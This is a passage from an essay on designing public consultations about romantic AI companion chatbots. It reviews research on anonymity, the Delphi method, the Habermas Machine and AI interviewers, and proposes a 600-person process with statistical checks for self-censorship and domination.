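That weakens a more recent result. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes 36 workshops held in Britain in 2025 about AI in public services, with 280 people randomly assigned to meet online or in person. Participants' ratings of the quality of the discussion, including whether everyone had a chance to contribute, averaged 4.76 out of 5, with no detectable difference between the two settings. Ratings so close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear. Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more (9.26 against 8.75 out of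 10). Nesta also offers the platform it tested to organisations that commission such workshops.

### Hiding who is speaking

In a laboratory experiment published in 1991, Vitaly Dubrovsky, Sara Kiesler and Beheruz Sethna formed groups of one graduate student and three first-year undergraduates. When the groups met face to face, the graduate student dominated and was more often the first to propose an answer. First proposals had more influence than later ones. When the same groups made similar decisions by email, members took part more equally and undergraduates also made first proposals. The lecturer might lose some of his advantage over the companion user in the same way.

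Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021), in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. They analysed 275 moderated text chats on public policy, with 1,609 participants, most of them under 30. People usually appeared under their first names, with a randomly assigned picture. Nobody could interrupt, because comments appeared only when finished. Women posted 8% fewer comments than men but wrote about as many words. Non-white participants wrote 17% fewer words than white participants, and people over 65 wrote 24% fewer than those under 30.

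Men and women wrote more equal amounts in the chats when the moderator had a recognisably female name, but only because men wrote less. The researchers did not assign people or moderators at random, so the topic or the type of participant may explain some of these differences. Still, removing faces and voices did not close every gap.

Writing can also reveal who people are. Kennedy and colleagues trained a program to guess participants' age group, race and gender from what they wrote. It correctly identified whether a participant was young in 79.5% of cases, compared with 65.1% for always guessing the most common answer. For race, it was right in 67.6% of cases, compared with 55.5% for the same baseline. For gender, it did hardly better than guessing. People may be worse at this than software, but they could still tell a lecturer's prose from that of someone who left school at sixteen.

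Another feature of the chat system may help people with unusual views. Before each discussion, everyone privately reported which proposals they supported, and the system then showed all the totals at once. If four people in a group of ten support romantic roles, the companion user learns that she has three allies before she has to speak, and Asch's experiments suggest that even one would make speaking easier. If she is the only supporter, she learns that she has no allies, and the others learn that someone holds the view and may start to wonder who.

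The usual objection to anonymity is that it makes people ruder. Arthur Santana (2014) compared readers' comments about immigration on American newspaper sites. He judged 53% of the comments uncivil on sites that allowed anonymity, and 29% on sites that did not. The newspapers had chosen their own rules, so their readers may have differed in other ways. According to Gelauff and colleagues, a review by Dennis Friess and Christiane Eilders concluded that using real identities makes discussion more reasoned and civil but may discourage people from joining in. Kennedy and colleagues note that other studies found little incivility online, particularly in carefully designed forums.

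If the companion user speaks anonymously, nobody can tell her sister what she said, but someone may mock her more harshly than they would in person. Her testimony is also less convincing, because anyone could pretend to be a lonely woman who works night shifts. Organisers can reduce this doubt by checking participants' identities themselves and showing the group only pseudonyms.

### Votes without replies, and the Delphi method

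Polis, an open-source program for voting on statements, deals with mockery by leaving out the reply button. People can vote against a statement, but they can't reply to insult its author, ask her what she meant or point out a mistake. This protects people from criticism, but it also prevents the exchange of reasons that a Deliberative Poll depends on.

Participants still infer what others think from the statements they read, and those who join first see only the organisers' examples and a few early submissions. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, people cast an average of 38 votes each on a final list of 275 statements. If the software had chosen statements at random from that list, each participant would have had a 14% chance of seeing any particular one. If another participant had defended romantic roles, the companion user would probably not have known.

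Visible early votes can have a lasting effect. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments on a news site a single favourable vote as soon as they appeared. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than those left alone. Organisers can avoid this by hiding the totals until a person has voted, and by showing new statements more often until they catch up with older ones.

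Moderators have even more influence, since they decide which statements anyone sees. In *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024) point out that Polis relies heavily on human moderators, and they test language models in that role. A model would apply its standard to thousands of statements without the fatigue that affects human moderators. But if it treated personal confessions as irrelevant, it would remove all of them, whereas several human moderators would probably disagree about some.

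The Delphi method restores some of the exchange of reasons. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. Each person answers a questionnaire alone. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons given for unusual ones, but without names. People then answer again, and the process continues until the answers stop changing much. The lecturer can influence the group only through what he writes, and the others don't know he wrote it.

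In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They also did better than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. These results mostly concern questions with a correct answer, such as forecasts. They don't show that people give more sincere answers to questions about values.

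Delphi also puts some pressure on minorities. Suppose ten people rate the proposal to allow romantic roles from 0 to 10, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 9. The summary reports the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the answers, which runs from 2 to 4 and includes eight of the ten people. In a common version of the method, the organiser then asks the people outside that range to explain their answers. The companion user, who answered 9, must either write about her private life or move to 4 to avoid explaining. If she moves, the average drops from 3.3 to 2.8, and the group appears to be reaching agreement.

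### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator can collect private opinions and combine them without asking anyone to defend a number. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in the journal *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

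1. Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
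5. Members rank these drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's statement.
6. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these to produce revised drafts, which members also rank.
7. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. The system combined the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others, and the method has a rule for cases where no draft does. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people liked.

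The 5,734 participants in the 2024 study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, but the machine took seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers obtained similar results with a representative sample of the British public.

Encouragingly, a summariser of this kind does not have to favour the majority. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minority views more weight than that, perhaps because people in the minority had more to criticise and the revisions reflected their criticisms.

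### Can a fluent summary erase a view?

People in the study wrote to a machine instead of speaking to a group, so they had less to fear from one another. But the drafting could still leave out their views. For example, a group might include the companion user and four people who find romantic chatbots creepy. The system would predict how much each person would agree with each of two drafts, on a scale from 1 to 7.

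| Draft | Each of the four others | Companion user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not let chatbots act as romantic partners | 6 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Companies should allow it with safeguards, because some people rely on it | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |

The first draft has the higher average and wins a vote by four to one. Anyone reading it would think nobody in the group had disagreed. The second would win only under a rule based on the least satisfied member's rating. The researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system in 2022, and Tessler and colleagues point out that organisers could choose one that favours minorities. So whether her view appears depends partly on a setting that participants may never hear about.

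She can object at the criticism stage, and the 2024 results suggest that the revised draft would probably reflect her objection to some extent. But objecting takes effort, and she has to do it after reading a polished statement that presents the opposite view as common ground. Someone who already doubts that her opinion is respectable may take the statement as confirmation and write nothing.

Even the second draft loses a lot of detail. It includes the fact that some people rely on companion chatbots, but leaves out that she comes home from night shifts to an empty flat and that she fears a software update. In the data from "Shaping Our Future", examples and anecdotes were associated with larger changes of opinion. A statement written for everyone to agree to will tend to omit them.

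The prediction step adds another possible bias. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. If it misinterprets the companion user's paragraph, her simulated vote will be wrong. Members do rank the leading drafts themselves, but a draft she would have liked may already have been eliminated. High approval ratings won't reveal this error, since people can approve of a vague statement that omits what they most wanted to say. Organisers would learn more by asking each person whether the final statement contains their view, and by publishing the original paragraphs without names.

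Other critics object to AI mediation itself. Carlos Saura García argues that such systems risk weakening people's independence of judgement and replacing human conversation with opinions formed by algorithms. Group members have a say in the result because they rank, criticise and choose the statements. But they respond to the machine's drafts rather than to one another, and never have to listen to the person they disagree with.

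An AI system can also add missing arguments to a conversation between people. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a chatbot that follows a written discussion and adds points. In one exchange about AI in health care, participants had discussed speed and bias, and the bot asked whether they had considered reliability. It broadened the discussion even when participants knew it was an AI. A bot could make the case for romantic roles when everyone who believes in it is too embarrassed to speak. It can't supply their experience, though, and the group might conclude that only a machine would defend such a view.

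### Telling a machine

The companion user could answer an AI interviewer's questions instead of joining a group. There is fairly good evidence that people admit more when no person is listening. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked American university graduates about topics such as poor grades, and checked some of the answers against the university's records. The graduates were more truthful about embarrassing facts in an online questionnaire than with a telephone interviewer. Truthfulness with a recorded voice on the telephone was between the two.

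People's beliefs about the listener also matter. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed more sadness. If candour depends on that belief, an AI interviewer will lose much of its advantage once users of an AI companion learn that the company's staff will read the transcript.

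The largest recent experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025), randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI gave more information relevant to hiring and received 12% more job offers. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick it, perhaps because they expected a machine to be less judgemental. But job applicants want to make a good impression, so giving more information doesn't necessarily mean they were more candid.

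Other participants don't hear what a participant says in an interview unless the organisers pass it on. The interviewer can also lead her. If an AI interviewer responds warmly when she describes her AI companion, she may describe the companion more favourably. This makes a warm AI interviewer an odd choice for asking whether people should have warm relationships with AI.

### Who stays away

These studies measured people who had agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked whether people would take part at all if they knew AI was involved. In February 2025 they showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. Each person saw six tasks, three randomly attributed to AI and three to humans.

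When AI did the task, people were less interested in taking part (by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected the discussion to be worse (by 0.29 points, or 0.22 standard deviations). They were especially reluctant to let AI summarise arguments or combine opinions, which is what the Habermas Machine does. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

These average effects are small, but they vary a lot with people's attitudes to AI. The loss of interest grew by 0.13 points for each point by which someone rated the risks of AI above average. A person one standard deviation above average in rating AI's risks would therefore lose 0.47 points of interest, while a person one standard deviation below average would lose only 0.13 points. People who saw more benefits in AI, or who thought it could have human qualities, also minded less.

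The survey asked about an imaginary event, and people may change their minds after trying an AI mediator, since participants in the 2024 study liked the mediator's statements. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that such experiments often pay or require people to take part, while a real consultation has to attract volunteers who have never used an AI mediator.

Losing people who don't want an AI mediator is a serious problem in a consultation about AI, because they are likely to have different opinions on the subject. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people, half of whom are wary of AI. A ban on companion chatbots is supported by 60% of the wary and 20% of the others, or 40% overall. With a human moderator, 40% of each group accepts the invitation, so support among participants is also 40%. With an AI mediator, only 30% of the wary accept, while the others' acceptance rate stays at 40%. The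 event then has 150 wary participants and 200 others, and support for the ban is 37%.

That error of three percentage points is as large as the one an average spiral of silence would cause in a discussion where 72% of people speak. An AI mediator that got every supporter of the ban to speak up might only replace the error caused by silence with the earlier one. Weighting by age, gender and education would do little to correct that earlier error, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find that attitudes to AI cut across those categories.

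Staying away harms the final count more than attending in silence, because only people who attend can answer the private questionnaire at the end. Organisers could let people choose between a human moderator and a machine, as the recruitment firm did. That would keep some wary participants, but the two versions would attract different kinds of people, so a difference between their results might come from the participants rather than the method.

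## A worked design for a public input process

Hiding names, sharing out turns and collecting opinions in private each solve part of the problem, so an organiser would have to combine them and then measure the remaining distortion. The proposed design below does this for the question of romantic chatbots. It draws on evidence from experiments, polls and surveys, but none of the consultations described so far has combined all its steps. Some of its numbers, such as the cut-offs for the checks, are judgement calls.

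A company asks 600 adults whether its companion chatbots may act as romantic partners for adult users. Lawmakers have already started to restrict such chatbots for minors. *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (Sixth Tone, 2026) reports on the Chinese rules. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a European Commission proposal to stop companions that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve American states with laws on these products, which aim particularly to protect minors. Companies still have considerable choice in what they offer adults.

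### The question and the people

The wording of the question could matter more than the discussion. Chang and colleagues report that after Meta's 2023 forum, 38% of Brazilian participants agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships", while 64% agreed that users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. In Germany the figures were 37% and 47%. The more popular proposal doesn't require users to be informed, but it also doesn't mention romance.

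The organisers should therefore mention romance explicitly and word the question the same way every time: "Should the company let adults who know they are talking to an AI choose a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner?" People choose one of five answers, from strongly oppose (0) to strongly support (1), or say that they don't know.

At the 2023 forum's rates of interest and turnout, the organisers would need to interview about 4,600 people and invite about 1,540 of them to end up with 600. An independent body sends the invitations, because people may be less frank with the company whose product they use. It tells invitees they can keep their cameras off.

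Everyone invited answers the questionnaire alone, before any contact with other participants. This records their opinions before any group has influenced them. It also shows whether the people who then stay away hold different views from those who come. Without these answers, the organisers could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the discussion. Each questionnaire carries a code number so the organisers can later compare people's answers with who spoke. The recruitment firm keeps the list that matches codes to names.

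### In the rooms

The organisers divide the 600 people at random into 60 groups of ten, so that people with different views and backgrounds hear one another. If 37% support romantic roles, each supporter has less than a 2% chance of being the only one in their group. But if companion users make up 5% of participants, or 30 people, each has a 63% chance of being the only user in their group.

Placing the users in pairs would give each a possible ally, but only 15 rooms would then include a user, compared with about 24 under random assignment. An optional separate session avoids this trade-off. On the evening before the event, anyone who has used a companion chatbot can join an hour's conversation by voice, under a pseudonym. The organisers offer it to all 600 people, so receiving the offer doesn't reveal who has used one. Every mixed group then gets a page of what people said there, without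 names. The companion user can describe her night shifts once, to people who are unlikely to find them strange, and all 60 groups will read about them.

On Saturday the mixed groups talk for 90 minutes, each with a human moderator, because an AI moderator might keep away people who distrust AI. Participants introduce themselves by first name only, and nobody asks about jobs or education. A lottery decides who speaks first. After that, anyone who has not yet spoken goes to the front of the queue. Each turn lasts 45 seconds. The moderator begins by asking what people have experienced or seen, so that a story counts as a contribution from the start. Participants submit questions for the experts privately, so a question doesn't need the group's backing to reach the panel.

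As in the Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues studied, nobody votes in front of the group, even by a show of hands. Moderators never announce how many people are on each side.

At the end of Saturday's session, everyone writes down an answer and a reason. A lottery has already assigned 30 groups to give traceable answers and 30 to give untraceable ones. In the traceable groups, people sign their forms, knowing that the moderator may invite them to explain their reasons on Sunday. In the untraceable groups, the forms have only a group number, and the moderator paraphrases the reasons on Sunday without knowing who wrote them. Each moderator leads equal numbers of both kinds of group, so that a persuasive moderator doesn't distort the comparison.

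The lottery assigns whole groups because whether one person signs affects the others. If one person in ten handed in an unsigned form, the others could work out whose it was. What people read and hear on Sunday also depends on what everyone in the room was willing to write on Saturday.

Unsigned forms should make a difference only to people who are worried about being identified. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that people distort their answers only when they think of someone who might learn the answer, believe they know what that person wants to hear, and expect to suffer for saying something else. The form removes the chance of discovery, but it works only if people trust it. The organisers should therefore ask everyone afterwards whether they think anybody could find out what they wrote. If most people in the untraceable groups say yes, the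 organisers could learn nothing about self-censorship from a similar result in both halves.

On Sunday the groups hear the experts and talk again, and then all 600 people cast a private final ballot. Software shuffles ten single-use codes for each group and keeps no record of who received which, so each ballot shows the person's group but not their identity. The company should treat the results of this final ballot as the participants' advice.

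### From the ballot to the specification

Two people who did not moderate any of the groups draft a summary of the results and the participants' reasons. Every participant then receives the draft and says anonymously whether it includes their view and whether it includes the reason that mattered most to them. The drafters publish the objections along with the changes they made in response.

If at least 10% of the ballots, or 60 people, support a losing position, the organisers also publish a minority report. Supporters of that position write it under pseudonyms in a shared document. Without this report, the companion user might see her opinion reduced to a clause saying that some participants disagreed.

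Finally, the company keeps a public record of how each view affected the model specification, or why it didn't. For example, participants might ask for a month's notice before a romantic companion's personality changes. The record would give the level of support, the company's decision to promise only two weeks, its reason and the exact sentence it added to the specification. By comparison, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists what participants supported and calls the findings "a helpful perspective", but doesn't name any rule or product that changed as a result. People have little reason to risk embarrassment if they can't tell whether their input had any effect.

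### Four checks

The organisers calculate four figures and decide before the event what they will do about each.

| Check | Formula | Result that prompts a change |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking ratio | category's share of speech ÷ its share of members | Below 0.8 |
| Silence rate | members who never speak ÷ all members | Above 10%, or twice as high in one category as in another |
| Traceability gap | support in untraceable groups − support in traceable groups | More than 10 points in either direction |
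| Domination, D | (group mean after − group mean before) × R, averaged over groups | Above 0.03 |

If people without degrees make up 55% of the members and do 44% of the talking, their speaking ratio is 0.8. When a category makes up half the members, a ratio of 0.8 means the other half speaks 50% longer. In "Shaping Our Future", men's lead over women would have passed that limit on the second day but not on the first. If speaking times vary as much as they did there, chance alone could move the ratio for a category containing half of the 600 people by about 0.08, so 0.8 is a clear signal across the whole event but would mean little in a single room.

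The organisers calculate the speaking ratio and the silence rate on Saturday evening. If either crosses its limit, on Sunday the moderators offer everyone a turn before anyone gets a second one, and read out comments sent privately. The organisers should also compare the silence rate of people who supported romantic roles on the first questionnaire with that of people who opposed them, since silence skews the discussion only if one side is quieter.

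A large traceability gap means that what people sign is a poor guide to what they think. The organisers should then report no support figures based on the signed forms or the transcripts, and should use unsigned forms in every group next time. The final ballot, which is untraceable for both halves, helps to interpret the gap. If the gap disappears in that ballot, people had probably adjusted what they wrote without changing their opinions. If it persists, signing may have changed the discussion, or people may have felt bound by what they had signed.

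D is positive when a group moves towards its advantaged members' initial view. The organisers need only the group's average from the final ballot, so they can calculate D without knowing who cast which vote. But D is imprecise for one question at one event. If group averages shift as much as they did in the 21 Deliberative Polls, the average D over 60 groups has a margin of error of about 0.03, while the averages in those polls were all within 0.015 of zero.

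If D is high, the organisers should read the transcripts before they blame deference, because a persuasive briefing could produce the same result. They could also give the briefing to a few hundred other people who don't meet, to see how much of the movement came from reading it. If the discussion seems responsible, the next event could let people without degrees talk among themselves first.

### What 600 people can show

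The final ballot is fairly precise, but the checks on it are much less so. For two arms of 300 people, with support near 50% in each, the 95% margin of error for the traceability gap is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300) = 0.080

or about 8 points. That assumes 600 independent answers. People who have spent a morning in the same room tend to answer alike, so ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance. With m people in a group and a correlation of ρ between the answers of people in the same group, it is

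design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Multiplying the margin by the square root of that raises it to about 9.6 points. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and with a correlation of 0.10 the margin would be 11 points. At a correlation of 0.05, the final ballot, which combines all 600 people, has a margin of about 5 points.

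Groups of six would reduce the margin for the gap to about 9 points, but that small gain in precision isn't worth needing 100 rooms instead of 60 and leaving more people without an ally.

A list experiment could estimate hidden support without relying on trust in the unsigned forms. But if the organisers gave each list to 300 people before the event, and the counts had a variance of 1, the margin would be

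1.96 × √(1 ÷ 300 + 1 ÷ 300) = 0.160

or 16 points. The lists in past studies varied a little less, which would bring it down to about 15. Judith Droitcour Miller, who introduced the method, also proposed giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to only one of them. Blair and colleagues report that this roughly halves the variance, but the margin would still be 11 points.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculate that a list experiment needs about 14 times as many people as a direct question for the same precision. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a later list of corrections, a list experiment with 1,000 people gives a better estimate than a direct question only if dishonesty shifts the direct answers by more than 5.6 points. The same calculation gives about 7 points for 600 people. Detecting that people are hiding something is harder still, because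 a study of 1,000 people has an 80% chance of finding a gap between the two methods only if the gap is at least 16 points. The design therefore leaves list experiments to national surveys with several thousand respondents.

Even the simpler comparison of signed and unsigned forms can detect only large distortions. The 600-person design has an 80% chance of finding a gap only if the true gap is about 14 points or more. On topics where researchers expected people to under-report something, the average bias was 3.5 points, and the design would have only about one chance in nine of detecting a gap that small. *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on statistics, warns that small studies can lead people to conclude wrongly that something has no effect. A company that finds a gap of three points should say that the true figure could plausibly lie between −7 and 13, and should not announce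 that its participants spoke freely.

The problem is worse for companion chatbot users, whom the question most concerns. If there are 30 of them, with 15 in each half, the margin for their traceability gap is about 36 points. Their written reasons and the separate session are more useful than any percentage based on 30 people. To compare their signed and unsigned answers properly, the organisers would have to recruit several hundred more of them and then give each of them less weight in the overall result.

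Splitting 600 people between countries would also be a mistake. Meta's 2024 forum had 887 participants from five countries, or about 177 each. If each country had run the comparison separately, each country's margin would have been almost 18 points. Repeating the same design helps more. Five forums of 600 people, with the same question and forms, would together reduce the margin from 9.6 points to about 4.3. No company has to run all five, since several firms already share the Industry-Wide Forum.

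### What the protections cost

If answers are untraceable, the organisers can't follow them up. Someone might write that her chatbot had encouraged her to stop taking her medicine, and the organisers could neither help her nor check the story. They can offer a separate form for contact details, but the most frightened people are the least likely to use it.

The final ballot also hides who changed their mind. Luskin and colleagues describe a version of D that gives the advantaged and disadvantaged sides equal weight, which avoids the odd results that the usual D can give when one side is small. But this version requires breaking down the final answers by a trait such as education, and if only one person in the group left school at sixteen, the breakdown would identify her ballot. The design gives up this better measure to keep ballots like hers anonymous.

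People may answer less carefully when nobody can hold them accountable for their answers. The Psychologist reports that Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues (2012) warned researchers not to assume that anonymity improves answers, especially from students who fill in questionnaires for course credit. They also thought the problem might not arise when people speak to an interviewer who promises confidentiality. Volunteers who give up a weekend probably care more than those students did. Even if a tenth of them chose at random between yes and no, support of 37% would appear as 38%, so carelessness could hardly explain a gap of ten points. Carelessness could harm the written reasons more, so the organisers should compare how many people in each half left that box empty.

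A deeper objection is that people who advise on rules for everyone owe the others an explanation. A moderator can ask someone in a traceable group why he wants to forbid a thing that does him no harm, whereas someone in an untraceable group can write "disgusting" without giving a reason. The design tries to keep some of this duty by holding the discussion openly and making only the ballot secret. Under this compromise, people in the traceable groups accept more pressure so that the organisers can measure its effect. They should know this before they agree to take part, and be free to decline when the moderator invites them to explain.

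Using so many remedies at once also makes it hard to tell which worked. If people without degrees speak as much as graduates, the reason could be the queue, the moderators or that nobody mentioned their job. Only the signing of forms is randomised, so it is the only step whose effect the organisers can estimate. They chose to protect participants with every remedy that seemed likely to help, but measuring what each one contributes would have required withholding some.

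A second lottery could partly solve this without adding participants. It would assign half of the traceable groups and half of the untraceable ones to an ordinary first-come queue, and the rest to the queue that favours people who haven't spoken. The comparison of signed and unsigned forms would still have 30 groups on each side, and so would the comparison of queues. But each result would be an average over both versions of the other step. To learn whether unsigned forms matter less when the queue is fairer, the organisers would have to compare two differences between sets of 15 groups, and the margin would double to about 19 points.
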